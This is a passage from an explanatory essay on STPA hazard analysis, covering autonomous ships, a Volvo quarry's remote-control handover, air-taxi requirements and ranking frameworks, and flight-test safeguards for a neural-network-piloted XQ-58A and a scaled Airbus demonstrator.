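In their abstract, Hasbullah and Theotokatos describe combining STPA with model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep a system's requirements, parts and behaviour in linked computer models. In the paper, they carry out only the STPA and leave the modelling to future work. Another Aalto team, Farokhi, Basnet and Valdez Banda, combined the two in *Mitigating Unsafe Control Actions in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025). They used diagrams in SysML, a common modelling language, to analyse a ship in the icy winter waters of the Baltic Sea.

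This version of STPA replaces the control structure with a sequence diagram. Each participant has a vertical line, time runs downwards, and horizontal arrows represent messages. Arrows to the right count as control actions and arrows to the left as feedback. In the example, the port authority first gives clearance. The navigation software then collects weather and ice data, scans its surroundings and calls an icebreaker if necessary, and the remote operator then approves the route.

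A sequence diagram makes timing problems easier to see. For example, an analyst can move the approval above the ice data and ask what the operator would then be approving. Engineers may already have such diagrams, so the safety team wouldn't have to draw its own. But the left-to-right rule works only if the modeller places every controller to the left of what it controls, and a single sequence doesn't show who has authority over whom. Farokhi and colleagues say their approach reduces analysis time but give no measurements.

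The analysis covers the supervisor in little detail. It lists "Approve navigation plan and monitor" as one control action, although approving is a command and monitoring means taking in feedback. One resulting UCA, that the operator "approves and monitors too-long", is hard to interpret. The analysis works through causes and safety requirements for the ship's sensor scans, such as checking that the sensors are operational before requesting a scan, but not for a bad approval by the operator.

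### A quarry with too many signals

Unlike the ship designers, the designers of an automated quarry had too much detail. Volvo's Electric Site project used a fleet of autonomous haulers to carry crushed rock between two crushers, alongside an excavator and a wheel loader with human drivers. When analysts put everything from the engineers' detailed blueprints into the control structure, it became too complicated to use. The blueprints also omitted some commands, such as a manager waving a hand.

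Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat describe three remedies in *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS* (an SoS, or system-of-systems, is a group of independent systems that work together). They draw each machine or system as a single box, whatever it contains. They write down how people will use the system and include only the signals that this use requires. Finally, they check whether two signals changing at the same time could cause a hazard.

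*Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, by Baumgart and Punnekkat, is part of guidance from the University of York. It applies the standard STPA steps to the change from autonomous to remote control at the same quarry. A site operator monitors the quarry from a control room, and a program called Fleet Control assigns the haulers their missions. A separate remote operator can take over one hauler, for instance to start it in the morning or remove it for repair.

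The remote operator first sends "Request Control" to Fleet Control. If Fleet Control accepts, it grants control to the operator and sends "Approve Checkout" to the hauler, which switches to remote mode. The analysts found 15 UCAs in this exchange. In one of them, Fleet Control sends "Approve Checkout" unintentionally during normal operation. The hauler stops following Fleet Control's commands, but no remote operator has taken over, so it may keep moving with nobody in control. The analysts linked this UCA to all four of their hazards, which include coming too close to people and entering a dangerous area.

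Baumgart and Punnekkat give two possible causes, a fault in Fleet Control's software and a transmission error, but do not derive a requirement from them. To derive one, it helps to replace "unintentionally" with the actual state of the quarry: Fleet Control sends "Approve Checkout" *when no remote operator is ready to control the hauler*. Inverting this gives a first constraint, that Fleet Control must not send the message in that situation.

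This constraint doesn't cover a transmission error, because Fleet Control may never have sent the message that the hauler receives. The hauler needs its own requirement to stop after receiving "Approve Checkout" and not move again until the remote operator has confirmed taking control. This would work for both causes. It would also help if somebody pressed "Request Control" by accident and Fleet Control responded correctly to the mistaken request. A tester could check the requirement by sending the message to a moving hauler while the remote control is switched off.

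This requirement extrapolates from the published analysis, but it fits the team's advice. In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat recommend adding extra states, feedback for critical messages and safe states where necessary. Here, the extra state would be a waiting state, the feedback would be the operator's confirmation, and the safe state would be a stationary hauler.

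### When the hauler and Fleet Control disagree

The same paper describes a problem that the team did not find using the table of UCAs. They simulated the exchange with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between circles that represent states. In some runs, the hauler had tokens in "autonomous" and "remote" at the same time. A real hauler cannot be in both modes, but the result led the team to a realistic case in which a remote operator hands control back by mistake and immediately requests it again, while Fleet Control's command to return to autonomous mode is still on its way. If the delay is long enough, the hauler may end up in the wrong mode.

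Stopping the hauler until the operator confirms would not fully solve this problem, because an old "return to autonomous mode" message could arrive after the confirmation. The designers could number the messages and have the hauler ignore any that are out of date.

Baumgart and colleagues overstate STPA's limits when they conclude that it cannot find such cases because it examines one control action at a time and leaves out the states of the systems involved. Each controller in STPA has a process model, so an analyst could write "Fleet Control believes the hauler is in autonomous mode, but it is in remote mode" as a loss scenario. STPA-Teaming also examines combinations of commands directly. The simulation is still useful because it can run through many delays that an analyst would not think to try. But the team simulated only one hauler with two modes, and warns that larger nets become hard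 to build correctly and maintain.

### Recording what the analysts assumed

All of these teams had to guess at parts of the design, and later teams can check those guesses only if they were written down. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, shows how to record them, using the example of an autonomous machine that carries goods around an industrial site. Before starting the STPA, Berger lists assumptions about the machine's speed, sensors, traffic rules and staff in a long table. One assumption is that the supervisor assigns missions while a separate remote operator steers.

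Such a table also lets readers compare assumptions. Berger assumes that the machine can stop within the distance at which it observes an obstacle. The table also says that its safety sensors detect people at no more than 4 metres, and that stopping from top speed takes about 15 metres on dry asphalt. The assumption can hold only if the machine's other sensors have a longer range, or if it slows down first. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a machine that needs 15 metres to stop at 30 km/h would have to be travelling below about 15 km/h to stop within 4 metres.

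The ship and quarry teams recorded their assumptions less systematically, and they got to different points:

| Analysis | How far it got | Important assumption | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaal and colleagues | Control structure for navigation | Software takes over the crew's functions one by one | The MASS Code keeps a human master |
| Hasbullah and Theotokatos | UCAs and countermeasures | Published sources describe a remote centre well enough | They propose collecting data from real operations |
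| Farokhi and colleagues | Requirements for sensor scans | The operator approves the route after all the data have arrived | They report no test |
| Baumgart and Punnekkat | UCAs and causes | A late request for remote control is harmless | Simulation revealed a conflict over the hauler's mode |

None of the four teams reports checking its analysis against a finished design. Chaal and colleagues planned to check their control structure for completeness and consistency. Two years later, Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues instead applied STPA to a ship's seawater cooling system (*Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships*, 2022). Farokhi and colleagues returned to navigation but drew new diagrams, so their work doesn't confirm the earlier control structure either.

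The quarry assumption could most easily become false. A late request is harmless if people use remote control only to start haulers and take them away for repair. If the site later lets the remote operator take control of a hauler heading towards a person, the same delay could kill someone, and the analysts would have to change the entry they marked "not hazardous".

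## Air taxis and turning loss scenarios into requirements

The quarry analysts marked a late request for remote control "not hazardous" because they were thinking of routine uses. A requirement also has to hold in situations its writers did not consider, so a team needs a way to work through the contexts before writing one.

The first requirements come from inverting hazards and unsafe control actions (UCAs). For an air taxi that flies itself while a pilot on board supervises, the UCA "the software returns control to the pilot when the pilot is not ready" becomes "the software must not return control to the pilot when the pilot is not ready". Inverting a UCA only changes its grammar. It is harder to make sure the list of UCAs includes every context that matters.

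### A formal version of the UCA

Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives UCAs a mathematical form so that a computer can help with this. A UCA is a set of four things, (S, T, CA, C):

- S is the controller.
- T is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action.
- C is the context.

Thomas's example is an automatic train door. The controller (S) provides (T) the "open doors" command (CA) while the train is moving (C). Thomas treats the link to a hazard as a test that these four parts must pass, while the later handbook counts it as a fifth part.

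The context is a list of conditions, each giving one variable a value, such as "the train is stopped". The variables come from the hazards. If one hazard is that the doors open away from a platform, the controller's process model has to include the train's position. A program can therefore list every combination once the team has identified the hazards, controllers, commands and values, usually well before the detailed design. The engineers then cross out the combinations that aren't hazardous. Extra columns cover commands given too early or too late.

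### Returning control to the pilot

The imaginary air taxi example uses the command "return control to the pilot" and three variables: whether the pilot is ready, whether the software can still fly safely, and whether the aircraft is currently avoiding a collision. It assumes that a handover takes a few seconds, during which nobody steers reliably.

| Row | Pilot ready? | Software able to fly? | Avoiding a collision? | Return control | Do not return control |
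|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Unsafe** | Safe |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Safe | **Unsafe** |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | **Unsafe** | **Unsafe** |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | **Unsafe** | Safe |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | **Unsafe** | Safe |
| 7 | No | No | No | **Unsafe** | **Unsafe** |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | **Unsafe** | **Unsafe** |

Inverting the unsafe entries gives three requirements:

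- The software must not return control when the pilot is not ready (rows 5 to 8).
- The software must not return control while avoiding a collision (rows 2, 4, 6 and 8).
- The software must return control when it can no longer fly safely (rows 3, 4, 7 and 8).

No software can obey all three in rows 4, 7 and 8. Thomas includes a check that flags any context where giving a command and withholding it both lead to a hazard, but the check can't resolve the conflict. On the train, the conflict arises when there is a fire while the train is moving, because passengers could fall out if the doors open and could be trapped if they stay closed. Thomas suggests giving passengers a way into the next carriage and, assuming they have one, marks "open the doors" as hazardous in that row.

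The air taxi's designers also have to change something outside the command. They could require the software to warn the pilot a set number of seconds before it expects to reach its limits, so that the pilot is usually ready in time. The software could not give this warning if a sensor failed suddenly, so the designers might also require a separate backup that can land the aircraft by itself, which they would not find by inverting a single row.

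The table also shows that the software needs feedback on whether the pilot is ready, and a hand on the stick doesn't prove that the pilot knows where the other traffic is.

Thomas applies the same procedure to the system's purpose, which exposes conflicts between safety and function. Passengers and regulators would probably expect the pilot to get control on request. But a pilot might ask for it during an avoidance manoeuvre, when the software must not hand it over. The pilot may have seen something that the software missed, or may be about to steer into the other aircraft. The team has to decide whether to risk refusing a pilot who is right or giving control to one who is wrong.

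### How the table grows

A table of *n* two-valued variables has 2ⁿ rows, so six variables give 64 rows and ten give 1,024. Variables with more values add rows faster. If the team adds battery charge to the air taxi's table as "enough", "low" or "critical", the eight rows become 24.

Analysts can merge many rows by writing "doesn't matter" for variables that don't change the result. Returning control to an unready pilot is unsafe whatever the other two variables are, so one row can replace four. Thomas reduces the eight combinations for opening the train doors to four rows this way.

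The table covers only the variables somebody put into it. None of the eight rows in the air taxi's table shows whether the software has already handed over control once and taken it back, which could easily confuse a pilot. The program that generated the rows would not detect this omission.

The table also identifies the UCA but not its causes, so the team still has to work out why the software would return control to an unready pilot. Perhaps a sensor treats a sleeping pilot's hand as a sign of readiness, or the pilot confirmed being ready ten minutes ago and has since turned round to help a passenger. Each of these scenarios needs its own requirement, such as a time limit on the pilot's confirmation. One row can easily produce five requirements, and a real system has many commands.

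### Air taxis from London to Silverstone

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations* (2025) shows how many requirements a real analysis can produce. An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. The regulator wanted to know which risks its rules did not yet cover and whether STPA was worth adding to its methods. Researchers at WMG, part of the University of Warwick, did the analysis with pilots, air traffic controllers, manufacturers and operators.

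The analysts began with helicopters flying from London to Silverstone on the day of the British Grand Prix, because the traffic is as heavy as air taxis might produce every day. Participants already knew about some of the unsafe control actions but had treated them as one-off experiences and done nothing. For instance, pilots waiting for clearance into Silverstone's restricted airspace could only keep apart by sight. The analysts concluded that aircraft there need to make their positions visible electronically.

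The analysts then replaced the helicopters with air taxis, which have a pilot on board and do not fly autonomously. They treated the aircraft as a black box. The results therefore concern pilots, air traffic controllers and organisations. Anyone designing an air taxi that flies itself would need to add its software as a controller.

Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, give examples of how the team got from a UCA to a requirement:

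| UCA | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control clears an air taxi onto a route where there is a conflict | Another aircraft has left its flight plan and nobody has noticed | Alert controllers when an aircraft's position, altitude or speed is not as expected |
| The aerodrome does not assign a transponder code when the airspace is congested | The controller misreads unclear data | Present the data in a standard visual format |
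| The operator releases an aircraft for flight without adequate checks | The process has got worse over time, for example through overwork | Review the team's performance periodically |

The alert is the best of these. It gives air traffic controllers feedback that the control structure lacked about aircraft that stray from their plans, and a tester could check it by flying a simulated aircraft off course. The periodic review is much weaker because a tester could not measure its stated aim, that the team "operates properly and safely".

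The team linked its UCAs directly to losses, skipping the hazards, because it was analysing interactions between organisations and the aircraft rather than a technical system. This also made the consequences easier for experts new to STPA to see, but it left the team without hazards to invert into constraints on the whole system.

### From 317 UCAs to 56 gaps

The analysis found 317 UCAs. The team looked for the causes of only the 110 it ranked highest, and found 377 causes and derived 432 requirements. That is about four requirements per UCA, so at the same rate all 317 would have produced about 1,240 requirements. This was only a high-level analysis, with one control structure for each of five phases and no detail inside any organisation or aircraft. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) puts the total number of requirements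 for a complex system at up to a few thousand.

More than half of the 432 were duplicates, because different causes often have the same remedy. Merging them left 202. The team selected 124 of these as high priority, and the regulator's experts found that existing regulations, policies or procedures did not cover 56.

Of the 56 gaps, 29 concern the operators of landing sites, 17 the regulator, eight air traffic control and two the airline. Twenty-seven of them, including all eight for air traffic control, also apply to today's helicopters, so the regulator could use them before air taxis arrived.

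The five phases contributed very unequally:

| Phase | UCAs | High-priority UCAs | Requirements, including duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory preparation | 124 | 53 | 234 |
| Preparation for the flight | 47 | 7 | 35 |
| Take-off | 75 | 31 | 97 |
| Cruise | 37 | 15 | 61 |
| Descent and landing | 34 | 4 | 5 |

More than half of the requirements come from licences, approvals and other work done long before the flight, and only five come from descent and landing. Landing an air taxi in a city probably needs more attention than that. The imbalance is partly due to how the team ranked its UCAs.

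### How the ranking works

*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks UCAs in two stages. Analysts first multiply a score for the severity of each UCA's losses by a score for its controller's position in the control structure. Experts then rate each UCA on five more factors, including how easily someone would detect it and how likely it is.

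Multiplying by position gives higher scores to controllers near the top, on the grounds that a regulator's mistake can affect everyone below. But the product is 160 when the regulator approves a flight too late and nobody notices, and only 40 when an operator releases an aircraft without adequate checks, although the second mistake could also kill people. The regulator appears only in the first phase, which helps to explain why that phase dominates the results.

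In the second stage, Chen and colleagues rank the requirements. Experts score each one on four factors, which have these weights:

- **Type of remedy (0.4).** Removing the cause through a different design scores highest, followed by smaller design changes, active safety devices, warnings, and finally training and procedures.
- **Regulatory coverage (0.3).** A requirement scores if no existing regulation covers it.
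- **Time (0.15).** Less effort scores higher.
- **Cost (0.15).** Cheaper scores higher.

If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a slow, expensive redesign that no regulation covers scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Quick, cheap training that no regulation covers scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6, so the redesign ranks slightly higher. If a regulation already covers the redesign, its score drops to 0.4 and the training ranks higher.

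A computer then varies the scores by up to 10% and repeats the ranking perhaps a thousand times. A requirement's rank is stable if it stays about the same across these runs. Finally, the team multiplies each requirement's score by the score of the UCA it addresses and places the result in a coloured five-by-five grid.

Chen and colleagues overstate the outcome by calling it objective. The simulation shows whether small changes in the experts' scores would alter the order, but a mistake shared by the experts would carry through all thousand runs. The Civil Aviation Authority reports considerable differences between individual experts' scores for the same UCA, and a variation of 10% may be too small to represent them.

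Some of the published priorities are odd. A requirement that landing sites confirm the regulator has received their documents is in the highest of five priority classes. A requirement that air traffic control keep accurate, real-time data on all traffic, to prevent mid-air collisions, is in the fourth, although it addresses one of the highest-ranked UCAs. It ranks low largely because regulations already cover it. That is sensible for a regulator looking for gaps in its rules, but an engineer would be seriously mistaken to read "priority 4" as "less important". The framework also treats a cause as unlikely if a regulation covers it, which assumes that people follow the regulation and that it works.

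Multiplying scores causes a further problem. One of the 110 high-priority UCAs is that air traffic control gives a clearance too late to an air taxi waiting with a nearly empty battery. But this UCA's second-stage score is 0.00, so any requirement attached to it also scores zero, however cheap or effective it is.

The team used different ranking cutoffs for different groups so that each would have some requirements to consider. It took only the top class for landing sites but the top four for air traffic control. One requirement kept this way, for accurate and timely weather data, was among the 56 gaps. Chen and colleagues say they have validated the framework only on this case. The Civil Aviation Authority funded their work and plans to use the results, but it has not reported whether another group of experts would produce the same ranking.

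### Ranking by the strength of the remedy

*A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, proposes a different ranking for the US military. The military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, places each risk in a matrix by severity and probability. Gregorian and Yoo interviewed 23 people involved in managing such risks. Some described filling in the matrix to please a superior. Programmes with experimental components had no failure data, so managers had to make up the probabilities.

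Their matrix keeps severity but replaces probability with how strongly the design controls the risk. Applied to the imaginary air taxi, whose software might return control to an unready pilot, the scores would look like this:

| Kind of remedy | Points | Air taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the cause through design | 3 | A backup that can land the aircraft |
| Detect the problem and respond | 2 | A warning before the software reaches its limits |
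| Training and procedures | 1 | Practice in taking over |

Points for different kinds of remedy add up, but a second remedy of the same kind adds nothing. A warning and training together score 3, and the backup raises the total to 6, the maximum. A risk that the designers eliminate goes in a separate category. Some remedies eliminate a risk only in combination. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, for example, an autonomous mode helps only if something detects the problem and switches the mode on.

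To stay within the military standard, Gregorian and Yoo pair each range of points with one of the standard's terms for probability. A score of 3 corresponds to "occasional" and a score of 6 to "improbable". This pairing is the least convincing part of the proposal, because nobody has measured how often the accident would happen. If the warning and the backup depended on the same faulty sensor, they could fail together, as the Mars lander's three touchdown signals could, and the score would still be 6.

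The severity score also has a flaw. It runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and the analysts average the severity expected with each remedy and round down. Gregorian and Yoo describe a mountain path with a guard rail and a safety net. The net makes a fall harmless, so by itself it scores 4. The rail prevents falls but does nothing for someone who falls anyway, so it scores 1. The average is 2.5, which rounds down to 2 ("critical"), so adding the rail makes the path look more dangerous than it would with the net alone.

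Gregorian and Yoo admit that they chose a simple linear point scale for ease of use, and that people could manipulate the scores. They recommend that the people who design the remedies not also judge the severity. They tried the matrix on a hypothetical future helicopter, so it is unclear whether the matrix would change decisions in a real programme.

Both frameworks rate a redesign above training. Chen and colleagues' ranking includes cost and helps a team decide what to do first, whereas Gregorian and Yoo's matrix leaves cost out and describes the risk that would remain if the team did everything on its list. If a manager rejected the air taxi's backup as too expensive, the score would fall from 6 to 3, so the manager could at least see the consequence of the decision.

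### Requirements for US Air Force aircraft

Another MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, *Systems theoretic process analysis applied to Air Force acquisition technical requirements development* (Summers, 2018), looks at where STPA fits into buying an aircraft. In 2016, the US Air Force had 12 of its most serious class of aviation accident, with 16 deaths and nine aircraft destroyed. Its developmental tests also reveal design flaws so late that fixing them requires long, expensive redesigns. Summers argues that including people in the analysis from the start would help with both problems.

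Summers analyses two aircraft at different stages. The first is a conceptual replacement for JSTARS, a surveillance and command aircraft, for which the Air Force was then choosing a supplier. This analysis is high-level because a buyer at that stage has no design to examine and needs to say what the aircraft must do. The second is an uncrewed aircraft converted from a light aeroplane. The analysis of this aircraft is more detailed and informs the later phase in which the Air Force matures the technology and reduces risk. Summers also finds that STPA complies with the military's airworthiness handbook, and that inspectors could use STPA's documents when certifying an aircraft.

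The Air Force later asked the research organisation RAND how to improve its technical requirements. In *Improving the Technical Requirements Development Process for Weapon Systems*, Mayer, Shelton and colleagues (2022) are more reserved about STPA than Summers. They see potential in it but say there may not be enough evidence to determine how effective it is, and that other, proven tools provide many of the same insights. Using it across the Air Force would also require training and a lot of coordination, and would further strain staff who were already short of time. Their judgement carries some weight because they were not part of the group that developed STPA.

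### Ranking without probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so critics can fairly ask how a team with 400 requirements and the budget for 40 should choose. Ranking by severity doesn't narrow the list much when so many scenarios end in death. Elizebeth and colleagues note that some researchers have combined STPA with FMEA because STPA doesn't evaluate risk itself.

Thomas replies that probabilities for people and software are mostly guesses. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, operators released hydrocarbons into the open air instead of using the prescribed venting system. Supervisors had encouraged this shortcut, which saved time and had worked before, so it was close to normal practice. An analyst might still have modelled it as a random error with a small probability. Thomas also points out that experts' estimates vary widely and tend to be overconfident,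 and that nobody can check them without data. Estimates can be badly wrong even for hardware. Gregorian and Yoo report that the two aircraft battery malfunctions of 2013 occurred within 52,000 flight hours.

This is a good argument against putting exact numbers on human error, but a weaker one against rough comparisons, which people make anyway. The air-taxi team asked its experts how likely each unsafe control action was, so its ranking contains probability judgements, even though the team doesn't call them that. Gregorian and Yoo don't ask for likelihoods, but they then translate their points into words like "improbable".

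In early design, a team can put off some of the choice. Many requirements take little work to add while the system is still a diagram. Ranking a time limit on the pilot's confirmation against 400 other items would waste time when a programmer could just include it. Ranking matters more for expensive items such as the air taxi's backup.

For those, the team could estimate how often a dangerous context arises without guessing how often somebody will make a mistake in it. If an air taxi spends ten seconds avoiding a collision once in every 100 flights, and each flight lasts 20 minutes, it is in that context for one second in every 12,000. Simulated traffic could provide the real figure. The team should not multiply that figure by the average rate of handovers, because the software is most likely to reach its limits during a sudden avoidance manoeuvre.

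## Flight tests of a neural-network pilot and a remotely piloted aircraft

Early in design, a system's designers can choose between a better backup and a training course. Flight-test teams usually have fewer options because they receive aircraft that others have already built. They still have to work out what could go wrong on each flight, how the crew should respond and in what order to fly the manoeuvres. Several testers have used STPA to plan this work, and some of the flaws they found would have been much easier to fix during design.

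### A drone flown by a neural network

On 25 July 2023, the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours to test a neural network as its pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023), this was the first flight of the laboratory's machine-learning software on this aircraft. The test squadron carried out an STPA before the flight. Bowers, who works for the squadron, and Thomas describe this analysis in the presentation that also covers the hypothetical aborted landing.

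The software consisted of "agents" that had learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator, a technique called deep reinforcement learning. An agent takes in the aircraft's state, safety limits and surroundings, then sends three commands: how fast to roll, how hard to pull up or push down, and how much throttle to use. An agent's choice of commands is difficult to explain, and nobody could be sure that behaviour learned in a simulator would carry over to a real jet. In addition, one programme had developed the aircraft and another the agents before the two were combined.

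The squadron therefore surrounded the agent with three groups of safeguards:

- **On the aircraft.** Command limiters cut each command down to a permitted range, and an automatic cut-off disables the agent if the aircraft leaves its speed or altitude limits.
- **In the agent's software.** The developers trained the agent to stay within the limits, and it disables itself if it exceeds them.
- **In the test procedures.** The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time and must do so if the aircraft exceeds any abort limit. The team also hears before the flight how the agent might misbehave.

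Several people and programs share control of the flight. A test point, in the table below, is one planned manoeuvre or measurement.

| Controller | Main control actions |
|---|---|
| Test conductor | Start or abort a test point, order a recovery, keep the aircraft clear of weather and traffic |
| Remote pilot | Fly the aircraft, switch autonomy mode on or off, start a recovery |
| Autonomy operator | Load the agent's task, start the next test point, disable the agent |
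| Chase pilot | Coordinate by radio, for instance about weather and nearby aircraft |
| Agent | Request control, command roll, pull and throttle, disable itself |
| Command limiters | Reduce commands that are too large |
| Automatic cut-off | Disable the agent |
| Transition program | Level the aircraft, hold its speed and give control to the remote pilot |

The squadron held three working sessions. The first took four days, including training, and covered only the aircraft. The second took five days and added the AI. The third took two days and covered the AI in more detail. The analysts treated the AI as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards would be adequate.

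This is a sensible way to analyse a neural network because the team doesn't need to understand how the network reaches its decisions. The results also depend less on the particular agent, so much of the analysis should still apply after the developers retrain the network. But the analysis doesn't show which dangerous commands are likely, so the team has to take all of them seriously.

### Three gaps in the safeguards

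The command limiters checked each command separately and kept no record of earlier ones. To use invented numbers, if the limit were 60 degrees of roll per second, the agent could command 10 to the right, then 20 to the left, 40 to the right and 60 to the left. Every command would be within the limit, but the aircraft would roll from side to side more and more violently. Similarly, a hard pull and a closed throttle may each be acceptable, but together they slow the aircraft quickly. The automatic cut-off would respond only after the aircraft had gone outside its speed or altitude limits. Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres.

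The second gap concerned the cut-off, whose limits the team could not easily change. The only way to test it in flight was to take the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable limits, a team could temporarily raise the lowest permitted altitude from, say, 5,000 to 15,000 feet and descend through the new limit. If the cut-off failed, the pilot would still have 10,000 feet in which to take over. Bowers and Thomas recommend making such limits flexible and involving testers earlier in the design. An adjustable limit creates a new hazard, since somebody could forget to set it back, so the team would need to check it before each flight.

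The third gap was in the remote pilot's display, which showed whether autonomy mode was on but not whether the agent was flying. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, control passes between a person, a conventional autopilot and the AI software during a flight. The agent also has to request control before it gets it, and it can disable itself. A remote pilot who sees that autonomy mode is on might therefore wait for the agent to correct a dive when the agent is no longer in control.

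The squadron's diagram includes a signal showing whether the agent is in control, but it appears to go to the autonomy operator. If so, the remote pilot would have to ask a colleague, which takes time in a dive. Bowers and Thomas recommend giving the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

### Why the team fell back on procedures

Ordinary changes could close each of these gaps. A limiter could compare each command with those of the last few seconds, an engineer could make the cut-off's limits adjustable, and the remote pilot's display could include one more light. But the aircraft's design was already fixed by the time of the analysis. Changing the flight computer's software would have meant reopening work that its developers considered finished and retesting the aircraft.

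Bowers and Thomas write that some issues therefore required "band-aids". The team could add or change test procedures, which they call rather heavy-handed. For example, keeping the aircraft far from its limits protects it but reduces what the team can learn about the agent. The team could also tell the remote pilot to watch for growing oscillations, but people are slow at this. If the oscillations double every second, and the pilot needs two seconds to notice them and two more to disable the agent, they will have grown sixteenfold.

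A procedure cannot replace the missing test of the cut-off. The team can only treat the cut-off as unproven and rely more on the remote pilot, whose display shows incomplete information. The three gaps are therefore worse together than separately.

After the flight, a colonel quoted by DSIAC, a US defence information centre, said the mission had "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". Bowers and Thomas more cautiously call the safeguards "effective but imperfect". A successful flight is only weak evidence about safeguards that may never have had to act. The recommendations could still help with later flights, since the same squadron had flown the AI-controlled aircraft again by 20 September, according to Aviation Week's *AI-Flown XQ-58 Simulates Combat Mission In Second Test Flight* (2023).

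Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design and setting aside at least five days for a detailed analysis. They also recommend inviting the test team, the operators and people who know the system well, preferably in the same room. They add that STPA doesn't need to be a team's only method.

### The traditional test hazard analysis

Most flight-test teams already use their own method, test hazard analysis. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, traces the US Air Force's version to a 1977 accident at Edwards Air Force Base. Exhaust gas from the gun of an A-10 attack aircraft ignited during firing and starved both engines of oxygen. The pilot ejected and recovered. The test team had set no precautions, and its leaders felt that nobody had told them about the risk. The Air Force then began requiring a hazard analysis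 for every new test project.

The planners first list the test hazards, the dangers that the test adds to those of ordinary flying. For each hazard, they fill in a worksheet with its causes, its effects, procedures to prevent it and corrective actions in case it happens anyway. They then place the remaining risk in a matrix of severity and probability, and a board of senior engineers and pilots reviews the plan. Macedo and Cardoso Júnior (2024), in *From THA to Real-Time Monitoring*, relate this to the bowtie technique, in which safety staff use barriers to try to stop causes from leading to effects.

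This method is quick and makes good use of experience, but it depends heavily on who takes part. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis as a Practical Tool*, another thesis supervised by Leveson, Eisen objects that planners find hazards mainly by brainstorming. They often copy the whole report from a similar past test and edit it, which works badly when the new aircraft has software or forms of automation that the old one lacked. Planners also document each hazard separately, which makes the briefings long and disjointed.

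Reviewers can dismiss a danger that an experienced person has identified. A safety officer told Montes about a test in which a fighter was supposed to drop two new fuel tanks, one from under each wing. The officer wanted the team to plan for one tank getting stuck, which would leave the aircraft unbalanced. The review board rejected the idea because the manufacturer's figures showed that both tanks were almost certain to drop. In flight, one tank stuck, and the crew had no procedure for it, but they landed safely. STPA would have helped by keeping the scenario on the list regardless of its probability, although the officer had thought of it without STPA.

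### A model Airbus with six propellers

McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, compare the two methods from the point of view of testers new to STPA. They worked at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre on a 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers in place of its jet engines. Up to four crew members sit in a ground control station, but only the operator has the main flight controls.

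McCafferty and Bumgardner's list of losses included losing the mission or its data. A test flight can be safe and still fail because nobody recorded the measurements, and they note that the traditional process may overlook this kind of loss.

Drawing the control structure took several attempts. The team started from the engineers' block diagram and removed the parts that were not involved in control, but the result was very similar to the original. They had also mistaken the "Datalink Management Unit" for a controller, when it was an Ethernet switch, which only passes messages on. The diagram became useful after they asked the design engineers what each part was for.

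These conversations also corrected people's beliefs about the aircraft. Everyone on the team insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps, but the documentation indicated that it did. The engineer who had programmed the controller explained that the command was in the code but inactive. The team was right, but anyone planning a test from the documentation alone would have been wrong about the flaps.

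### From unsafe control actions to checklists

The team examined 33 control actions and found 73 unsafe control actions (UCAs). For each UCA, they listed causes and feedback failures in a table and wrote remedies next to them, instead of writing out every loss scenario in full. Two of their UCAs are especially useful examples:

| | Flaps | Control stick |
|---|---|---|
| UCA | The operator raises the flaps at low speed | The operator gives no stick input when the autopilot is not in control |
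| Cause | The aircraft is flying more slowly than the operator realises | The program that flies the test manoeuvres has failed and handed control back without the operator noticing |
| Feedback failure | The airspeed or flap position is wrong or missing, or the display does not mark the stall speed | The display indicates that the program is healthy, but not whether it is in control |
| Remedies | Know the stall speed, cross-check speed and altitude, say each command aloud before giving it | Sound a tone when control returns to the operator, have colleagues watch the mode and report failures |

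In the flaps example, one cause is that the display does not mark the stall speed, but the remedies rely on the crew remembering it. A mark on the display would be more dependable. In the other example, the team did recommend changing the equipment, by adding a tone. McCafferty and Bumgardner explain that test teams usually cannot change the aircraft but can influence small things such as instruments and the operators' displays.

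The control-stick problem is almost the same as the third gap on the XQ-58A. In both cases, the display shows that the automation is available, but the person in charge cannot tell whether it is flying the aircraft. McCafferty and Bumgardner knew of the XQ-58A study, so they may have been looking for this problem. Still, two design teams working on very different aircraft left out the same information.

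The team sorted its remedies into five groups: design recommendations, training, checklist items, general procedures, and checks that something works. Many of the checklist items are simple, such as checking the flaps before landing and not flying if the tail camera is broken, since the operator sees through it. The team then reclassified the checks that something works as potential test points instead of remedies.

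### What the Dutch team found difficult

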